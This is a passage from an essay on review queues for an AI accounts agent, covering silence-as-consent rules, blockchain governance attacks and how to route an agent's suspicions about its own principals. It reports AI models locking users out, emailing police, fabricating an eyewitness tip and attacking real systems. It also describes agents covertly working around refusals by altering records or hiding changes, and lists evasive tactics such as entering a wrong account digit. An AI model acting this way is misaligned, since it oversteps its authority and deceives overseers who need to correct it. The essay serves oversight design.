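If unanswered actions run automatically, the first window lets this one take effect 15 hours before anybody arrives on Monday. Counting only staffed hours avoids this, but the company then has to decide what it meant by 48 hours. If it meant two working days, the window should be 16 staffed hours, because 48 staffed hours would take six working days. The count also needs to exclude public holidays and the reviewer's leave.

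Pausing the clock over the weekend would be a bad choice for the supplier freeze, because the fraudster could collect payments until Monday. Urgent protective actions need somebody on call or a smaller action that runs immediately.

Staffed hours also do nothing about overload, which needs either fewer holds or more reviewing:

| Remedy | Held each day | Read each day | Left to the silence rule |
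|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Count only staffed hours | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Add a second reviewer for two hours a day | 60 | 60 | None, with no time to spare |
| Hold a quarter fewer actions | 45 | 45 | None, with half an hour to spare |
| Fewer holds and the second reviewer | 45 | 45 | None, with two and a half hours to spare |

Reviewers need spare time because actions don't arrive evenly. At month-end the accounts agent may propose twice as many payments as usual, and a reviewer with no spare time can't clear the backlog until an unusually quiet day.

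Reducing the number of holds is probably the best place to start, because it leaves the reviewer fresher for the rest. AWS suggests letting a reviewer approve a routine operation once and letting later matching operations run without review. It advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it easy to withdraw. It also advises either excluding riskier operations or confirming them again at intervals. For example, the finance manager could approve payments of up to £40 a month to one supplier's existing account, but not "payments to suppliers".

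HiveMQ also suggests cutting requests by asking a person only when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.85. This is much weaker protection, because an agent fooled by a forged invoice may still be very confident. AWS advises companies to classify risk with fixed rules rather than rely on a language model, which the same forgery could fool.

If the company adds a second reviewer, it should assign each action to one named person, because otherwise each reviewer may assume the other is reading it. AWS also recommends monitoring how many requests are waiting. The company could add an alert for any action that nobody has opened halfway through its window.

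### Beanstalk's 24 hours

People may also see a harmful action in time and fail to stop it. Beanstalk was a project on the Ethereum blockchain that issued a stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its users voted on changes to its code. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals. *Hack Analysis*, by gmhacker.eth, explains that one would transfer the project's funds to the attacker and the other would donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* notes that the donation drew attention because it appeared to be the purpose of the activity.

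Both proposals were public for the 24 hours that Beanstalk's emergency route required. "We thought it was very strange," the developers said afterwards, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, but they didn't realise an attack was under way. On 17 April, the attacker took control of the vote and drained the project's funds. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

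Two separate failures made this possible, the first of which was in the voting rule. The emergency route let a proposal run as soon as it was a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. Voting power came from money deposited in Beanstalk, and the attacker raised more than $1 billion with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. Within that transaction, the attacker gained the votes and ran the proposal before repaying the loan. Beanstalk's ordinary route ran a proposal only after voting had closed, so the attacker couldn't have used a one-transaction loan to pass it that way.

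The second failure was that, during the day the proposal was visible, nobody worked out what it would do. A sound voting rule would have stopped this attack even if nobody had read the proposal. With the faulty rule, better review might still have prevented the loss, but only if somebody could cancel the proposal or users had time to withdraw their money.

A Beanstalk proposal with no support would never have run, so the silence rule was not at fault. The attacker manufactured the approval that the proposal needed. Beanstalk later replaced the vote with a wallet that several community members control together. This removes the flaw that the flash loan exploited, but somebody still has to read what the wallet's controllers sign.

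The company can learn the most from the developers' unease. A reviewer who finds an action strange should be able to extend the hold without proving that anything is wrong. Holding the accounts agent's deletion for one more day would cost about £5 in storage.

### Votes that pass unless somebody objects

Some blockchain organisations treat silence as consent. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 organisations that token-holders run by voting. In all but Lido and Frax, a change needs a minimum number of votes in favour. Those two have votes that pass unless enough people vote against them.

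The attraction is that routine business can continue when few people vote. Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, only 5% of all voting tokens were used in recent votes at the organisations they studied. A rule requiring much more support than that would block nearly everything.

Anyone who can make a proposal can force everybody else to respond to it. Pahari and colleagues explain that only an authority may start votes of this kind, because attackers could otherwise exhaust the community with repeated harmful proposals. The defenders would have to notice and defeat every one, since the attacker would need only one to pass.

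The accounts agent can make proposals all day with almost no effort, so a veto window gives it much the same advantage over the finance manager. The company should allow veto windows only for listed types of action and cap how many can be open at once. Everything else the agent proposes should need approval.

A veto provides little protection when nobody uses it, as happened at Term Finance, a lending service on Ethereum. It ran vaults, which are pools of depositors' money that managers lend out. Managers' changes waited seven days, during which depositors could vote to veto them. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* explains that depositors first had to convert their shares into voting tokens, and almost none did. Nobody voted in any of the five veto votes held between August 2025 and June 2026.

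On 17 August 2026, an attacker bought shares in the largest vault for 0.5 ether and converted them, which gave the attacker 90.66% of the vault's votes. The attacker then proposed to empty the vault and voted in favour. The proposal was public for six days. Its first instruction cut the seven-day delay to zero, so the rest ran immediately when the attacker executed it early on Sunday 23 August. The attacker took $8.47 million in total through this and similar proposals at five other vaults. The largest depositor in the first vault converted its shares that morning, more than an hour too late.

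The proposal used the same wording as Term's routine notices, which told depositors to vote yes to veto a change. But BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) shows that the voting software carried out a proposal when the yes votes won, so a depositor who followed the notice would have supported the theft. The button labels in a company's queue should come from the queue software, never from the agent.

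Nexus Mutual and BlockSec found that the proposal needed a majority, which the attacker had bought cheaply because so few depositors had voting tokens. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, published on the day of the theft, had instead described it as passing because nobody vetoed it. BlockSec recommends a fixed minimum of participation as well as a percentage. For the company, this means requiring approval from two directors, for instance, rather than from "a majority of those who reply", which could be one person.

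BlockSec also points out that nobody had the power to cancel Term's proposals, so the delay only postponed the theft.

### Powers to cancel that nobody used

A power to cancel helps only if its holder uses it. Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough voting tokens to push through a proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or decline to carry it out. The attack on Yuan Finance succeeded because the veto holder did not cancel the proposal. Pahari and colleagues don't explain why the holder didn't act. They conclude that a veto holder has to know about every open vote and recognise malicious proposals before they take effect.

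Letting everyone cancel a proposal doesn't guarantee that anybody will, either. At Indexed Finance in November 2023, an attacker bought tokens, proposed to take control of the organisation's funds, voted and then sold the tokens before voting closed. Anyone could then have cancelled the proposal. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, nobody did, and the proposal failed only because opponents narrowly outvoted its supporters.

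People may also stop responding once they have won a few times. In 2024, a large investor proposed three times to move some of Compound's tokens into an arrangement that his group controlled. Voters clearly defeated the first two proposals. The third passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, after supporters cast 82% of their votes in the last 34 minutes. Pahari and colleagues suggest that some opponents stayed away because they expected it to fail again, though it drew more opposing votes than the second. The two sides later agreed to cancel it, and Compound created a role that could veto proposals.

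Some organisations guard against late surprises by extending a vote that reaches the minimum turnout near the end. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. A company could similarly extend a veto window if new information about the action arrives shortly before the window closes.

Companies can plant test items to check their reviewers, and attackers can use a similar test to find out whether anyone is watching. Synthetify, a service on the Solana blockchain, had been inactive for months when an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months in 2023. Nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition after seven days. Companies therefore have another reason to investigate a run of pointless requests.

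Reviewers who start late can still stop a harmful action if they pay close attention. In July 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to take over Yam Finance's reserves of more than $3 million. The team noticed the proposal two days later and stopped it, according to The Block's *Yam Finance thwarts governance attack aimed at hijacking its treasury* (2022).

### Who is responsible for an unread action

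When an action does harm because a reviewer had no time to read it, responsibility lies mainly with whoever decided how many actions to hold, how many reviewers to employ and what to do with actions nobody reviews. The reviewer with 60 actions a day, for example, could not have read 12 of them, however hard she worked. It is fairer to hold a reviewer responsible if the queue notified her and she had the time, information and power to stop the action.

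A manager who sets the queue to run unanswered actions has in effect approved them in advance. A named manager should therefore sign off on the rule after seeing an estimate of how many actions it will apply to and how much damage the worst could do. A rule that refuses unanswered actions also needs an owner, because a deletion that expires before anyone reviews it can break the company's promise to erase data, even if the reviewer did nothing wrong.

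The record should not treat silence as a decision. Where a company must keep a record of human decisions, HiveMQ recommends rejecting actions on timeout, because the timeout then "records a refusal". This stops the action from running, but an auditor could believe that a person considered the request and refused it. The record should have separate entries for "refused by a reviewer" and "expired unread", and for "approved" and "ran unread".

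AWS recommends logging who reviewed each request, when the system notified them, when they responded, what they decided and whether the request went to somebody else. It also advises saving the evidence before sending the notification, so that the record shows what the reviewer could have seen. An unread action needs a few more details. If nobody had answered the accounts agent's request to delete the customer records, which was due to expire on 12 November, its entry could look like this:

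| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Expired unread on 12 November at 10:00; nobody approved or refused it |
| Silence rule | Refuse; chosen by the finance director on 1 October |
| Notices | Finance manager, 2 November at 10:00; finance director, 9 November at 10:00 |
| Opened by | Nobody |
| Staffed hours available | 64 |
| Reviewer's workload | 60 actions a day, of which she could read 48 |
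| Consequence | Records still in use; storage costs continue |
| Next step | The finance director decides by 16 November whether to propose it again |

The window was long enough because it included 64 staffed hours, but nobody opened the request, probably because of the reviewers' workload. This entry would show the company that it needs fewer holds or more reviewers, and that a longer window would not help.

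The company should also report each month the share of held actions decided by the silence rule, broken down by type of action. A report that counted only approvals and refusals would make it look as if people had reviewed all 60 actions in the overloaded queue every day.

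## Queues for an agent that wants to act against its principals

A tired, absent or deceived reviewer still wants the company to do well. But if an agent comes to suspect the people it works for, the reviewer may be the person it wants to stop.

AI models have acted on such suspicions in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 would often lock users out of systems or email journalists and the police when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by those users. The testers had also given it access to a command line and told it to take initiative. Anthropic warned that such actions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* reports no case of this behaviour outside research.

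A queue prevents the agent from emailing the police on its own. The agent can propose the email, with the exact text and its evidence, and somebody who knows more can decide whether to send it. The agent may not know that the company's lawyers are already investigating, or that a strange payment was a legal settlement. Somebody may also have planted the evidence. If the agent could act alone, a forger could use a fake email to convince it that its manager was a thief and get it to stop an honest company's payments.

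### When the finance manager may be involved

Suppose the accounts agent learns two more things about the supplier whose payments it wants to freeze. The finance manager approved all 14 of the supplier's invoices, each for slightly less than £10,000, the amount at which the company requires a second signature. The company also once repaid her travel expenses into the same bank account that the supplier uses.

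Both facts could have innocent explanations. The contract may set monthly instalments of £9,800, and a clerk may have pasted the wrong account number into one of the records. But if the manager is involved, she is the worst person to review the freeze. It starts at once and lapses after three days unless somebody confirms it, so she could end it by doing nothing. She would also learn what the agent had found and could use the three days to alter the records.

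The queue should therefore use the company's own records to pick the reviewer, passing over anyone who set up the supplier, changed its bank details or approved its invoices. It shouldn't pass over people just because the agent accuses them, since the agent could then keep accusing reviewers until it reached one who agreed with it. If the agent suspects a reviewer whom the records don't connect to the supplier, the proposal can go first to an officer the company chose in advance, who decides whether that reviewer should see it.

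Splitting the proposal in two also helps. The freeze depends only on doubts about the supplier, so a duty manager can confirm it without reading anything about the finance manager. The allegation against her can go separately to the officer in a confidential note. If the problem turns out to be a clerk's mistake, only the officer will have read the allegation.

### Four ways to route the allegation

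| Who reads it | If the allegation is false | If it is true | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance manager | She can probably explain it in a minute | She can bury it and destroy evidence | Nobody else learns of it |
| An independent officer, such as the chair of the audit committee | One person suspects an innocent colleague | The officer may trust her too readily, or know too little to judge | One more person inside the company knows |
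| Two recipients | Two people suspect her | One can act if the other buries it | A leak is more likely and harder to trace |
| The AI developer | Its staff can't tell that it is false | They can't investigate, and may not want to upset a customer | An outside firm receives invoices and an allegation about a named person |

The independent officer is a better choice than the manager to receive the allegation, because the evidence connects the manager to the suspect payments. Without that connection, sending it to the manager would have real advantages. Fraud by managers is rare, so most allegations will probably be false, and she knows the most about the supplier. A small company without an audit committee could use its owner or its outside accountant. Whoever receives the allegation needs direct access to the invoices and bank records.

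With two recipients, the company must decide what happens if they disagree. Suppose each one, judging independently, rejects 20% of true reports and accepts 10% of false ones:

| Who must agree before the company acts | True reports buried | False reports accepted | True reports buried if one recipient is in on the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recipient, acting alone | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Either of two | 4% | 19% | 20% |
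| Both of two | 36% | 1% | 100% |

Whether one recipient or both must approve should depend on the action. Extending the freeze by a few days does limited harm if the suspicion is wrong, so either recipient should be able to do it. Reporting the manager to the police is much harder to undo, so both should have to approve it, and neither should have had any part in the payments. Two colleagues who talk to each other won't judge independently, so the real gain from a second recipient will be smaller than in the table.

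The developer is badly placed to judge a single allegation, but it could notice a fault in its model by comparing reports from many companies. If an update makes the model accuse finance managers at 300 companies in the same week, each company sees one allegation, while the developer could see all of them. Each company would only need to tell the developer that the agent made an accusation and whether it held up, without naming anyone.

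### What the conduct documents ask

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's models should behave, asks them to put safety ahead of ethics if the two conflict. Safety here mainly means not undermining people with proper authority to check or stop an AI system, even when the model is confident in its own reasoning. The constitution argues that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and people need to be able to find and correct them.

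Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model can object to instructions and refuse harmful requests, even from Anthropic. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes this as acting as a "conscientious objector". The constitution is more restrictive about reporting misconduct. For now, Claude should basically rule out reporting it to outsiders without authorisation, but it may use a reporting channel designated by a principal with the authority to do so. The constitution therefore allows something like a queue, but the company has to set it up.

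The company also has to say who has proper authority. Askell and colleagues write that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say, but the accounts agent can't easily work out who else in the company to trust. If the company has named the chair of the audit committee as that authority in advance, the agent doesn't have to guess.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A new section tells models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) adds that a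 model should flag its disagreements and any evidence that oversight has been compromised. It can warn people that they are making a mistake, but it shouldn't replace their decision with its own.

OpenAI has been consistent about this limit. It wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. The *Model Spec* (2025) told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. It also told them to default to inaction when two of its highest rules conflict. For an agent that makes payments, that would presumably mean neither freezing the supplier nor paying it.

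A model that must flag a problem needs someone to report it to. KIberblick mentions no queue, and no separate recipient for concerns about the person in charge. It does repeat one of the Spec's examples, in which an agent that automatically pays bills asks the user first if the bank details have changed. This works well when the user is honest, but if the finance manager changed the details herself to commit fraud, the agent would be asking her to approve the payment.

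Under the Spec, instructions from a developer, meaning whoever builds the application, outrank instructions from its users. The company can therefore write at the developer level that suspicions about staff go to the audit chair, and the finance manager can't cancel this by telling the agent to drop the matter. In the new version, users can explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. A company worried about a dishonest manager should restate the rule at the developer level and enforce the hold in software.

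Under both Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, the agent should stop rather than work around its principals. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Askell and colleagues say much the same about Claude.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

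On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent a false report to a police website. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the police department. The Philadelphia police confirmed that the website was theirs.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was in an automated test that had it invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one page described an unsolved murder and included a form for tips. Claude filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted it. The page contained no description of a suspect, and Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*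 (2026) reported that the model had made up the sighting.

Claude was completing a practice task and wasn't trying to expose a crime, so the case is weak evidence of how a model would handle a real suspicion. It does show that a model can send the police a plausible report with no factual basis.

A hold would have helped most when Claude submitted the form, because filling it in had no effect outside the test and Anthropic couldn't take it back once it was sent. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting other forms. To rule out this submission, whoever wrote them would have had to foresee a police tip line. A hold on every form sent to an outside website would have caught the tip without that foresight, and a reviewer would have needed only a few seconds to see that a language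 model could not have witnessed anything.

A test that visits random pages might produce too many forms for anyone to read, but the software could have refused them all because the tasks had no purpose outside the test. Running the test on copies of the pages would have been even safer.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the sender should have stopped it first. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A hold would have left a record on the first day, and so would a daily list of every form the models had sent.

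Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more selective control for a different problem. Software checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This control could also cover forms, but only if the software could recognise an ordinary-looking tip form as sensitive.

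### Two objections to making the agent wait

One objection is that harm continues while people deliberate. In the supplier case, the three-day freeze largely prevents this, because the fraudster collects nothing during the review. The company can authorise other small steps in advance. For example, the agent might hold only payments to the new bank account and keep paying the old one, or copy the invoices to a store that neither it nor the finance manager can alter.

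Some harms have no such step. Suppose a manufacturer tells its agent to write a safety certificate for a product that failed its tests. The agent should decline, but somebody else may write the certificate while the agent's report waits. Stopping the production line might prevent the sale, but it could be dangerous if the agent has misread the results. The company's best option is to have an on-call officer review such reports within hours. People may still get hurt if the report is true and the officer is slow.

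The other objection is that reviewers can suppress a true report. The company can make this harder by requiring a written reason for each refusal, keeping the record where reviewers can't edit it, and having an outside auditor read a sample of the refused reports. If a report expires unread, it should pass automatically to the second recipient. These safeguards don't help if the company's owner is the thief and chose the officer. The agent can then do little except decline to take part in the fraud.

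Would it be better to let the agent report directly to the police? That depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the reviewers are. Let q be the chance that its allegation is true, s the share of true reports that reviewers bury, and r the share of false reports that they stop. Let D be the harm from a buried report and A the harm from a false accusation. If a freeze has already stopped the losses, direct reporting does less harm when:

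q·s·D > (1 − q)·r·A

Suppose a buried report costs £100,000 and a false accusation does £50,000 of harm. These figures are invented, as are the error rates:

| Who reviews the report | s | r | How often the agent must be right for direct reporting to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody who buries everything | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| One honest officer | 20% | 90% | 69% |
| Two honest officers, either of whom can act | 4% | 81% | 91% |

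Even with a completely corrupt reviewer, the agent would have to be right at least one time in three. There seems to be no good estimate of how often a model's allegations against its principals are right, but the figure could be well below one in three because real fraud by managers is rare. If reviewers are burying reports, sending the reports to a second recipient as well is safer than letting the agent bypass both.

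The formula favours direct reporting more as D grows. If the agent believes that its company is about to poison a town's water, D may be thousands of times larger than A, and even a small chance of being right could justify a call to the authorities. This is the most difficult case for the queue. But a forger who wanted to make an agent act alone would invent this kind of emergency. It is probably better for an outside recipient, such as a regulator, to agree in advance to take urgent reports and check them, so that a person still decides whether to act on what the agent proposes.

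Operators would be unwise to rely on the agent to hold back when it has doubts. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. For its *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. The models did try to stop in some of the incidents, so their judgement has some value, but a hold works whether or not the model hesitates.

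### What the agent does while it waits

The accounts agent should carry on with its other work. It can decline to pay the suspect invoices as long as it says so, so that a person can still pay them. It shouldn't withhold all supplier payments until somebody investigates, because that would be using its refusal to force a decision.

The agent should also stay within its normal access. Reading the finance manager's email might settle the question, but it would invade her privacy because of two facts that may both have clerical explanations. If the agent finds more evidence against her in its ordinary work, it can add it to the proposal, and it must also add any evidence in her favour. If it finds a contract that sets instalments of £9,800, it should attach the contract at once and withdraw the allegation if nothing else supports it.

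If the finance manager asks why the supplier's payment hasn't gone out, the company can instruct the agent to answer that the payment is on hold and that the audit chair can explain. The agent shouldn't invent a technical fault, because nobody could then rely on anything it reported. The company could also send some routine holds to the audit chair, so that a referral to the chair doesn't always mean somebody is under suspicion.

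### After a refusal

Suppose the audit chair checks the contract, finds that the expense claim contained a typing error, and refuses the freeze. If the agent still thinks she is wrong, it can record its disagreement and continue to decline to make the payment, which a clerk can make instead. It shouldn't submit the same proposal again without new evidence, and the queue can enforce this by requiring the agent to state, with each new proposal, what has changed.

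The agent must also not seek the same result in another way, such as by marking the supplier's invoices as disputed, moving their payment dates back a month, entering an account number with one wrong digit, warning the supplier's bank, or persuading a junior clerk to complain. Each of these would delay or stop payments that the audit chair had decided to allow. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's updated Spec states that a model shouldn't get round a prohibition by delegating the action or doing it indirectly.

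Models sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said in its October report that most of Claude's unintended actions were of this kind, which it calls "persistence". Case studies on its Alignment Science blog describe agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. An open refusal is much easier for a company to deal with. If the agent declines to pay an invoice, a clerk can pay it that afternoon, but if it secretly changes the account number, the company may believe for weeks that it has paid.

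The queue can watch for this by tracking the effect the audit chair refused. For the next 30 days, say, any agent action that would delay or reduce payments to this supplier could go to her first, along with any email about the supplier to someone outside the company. She should also give the agent a short reason for her decision. "Instalments agreed in the contract" is enough to stop it flagging the next invoice for £9,800.
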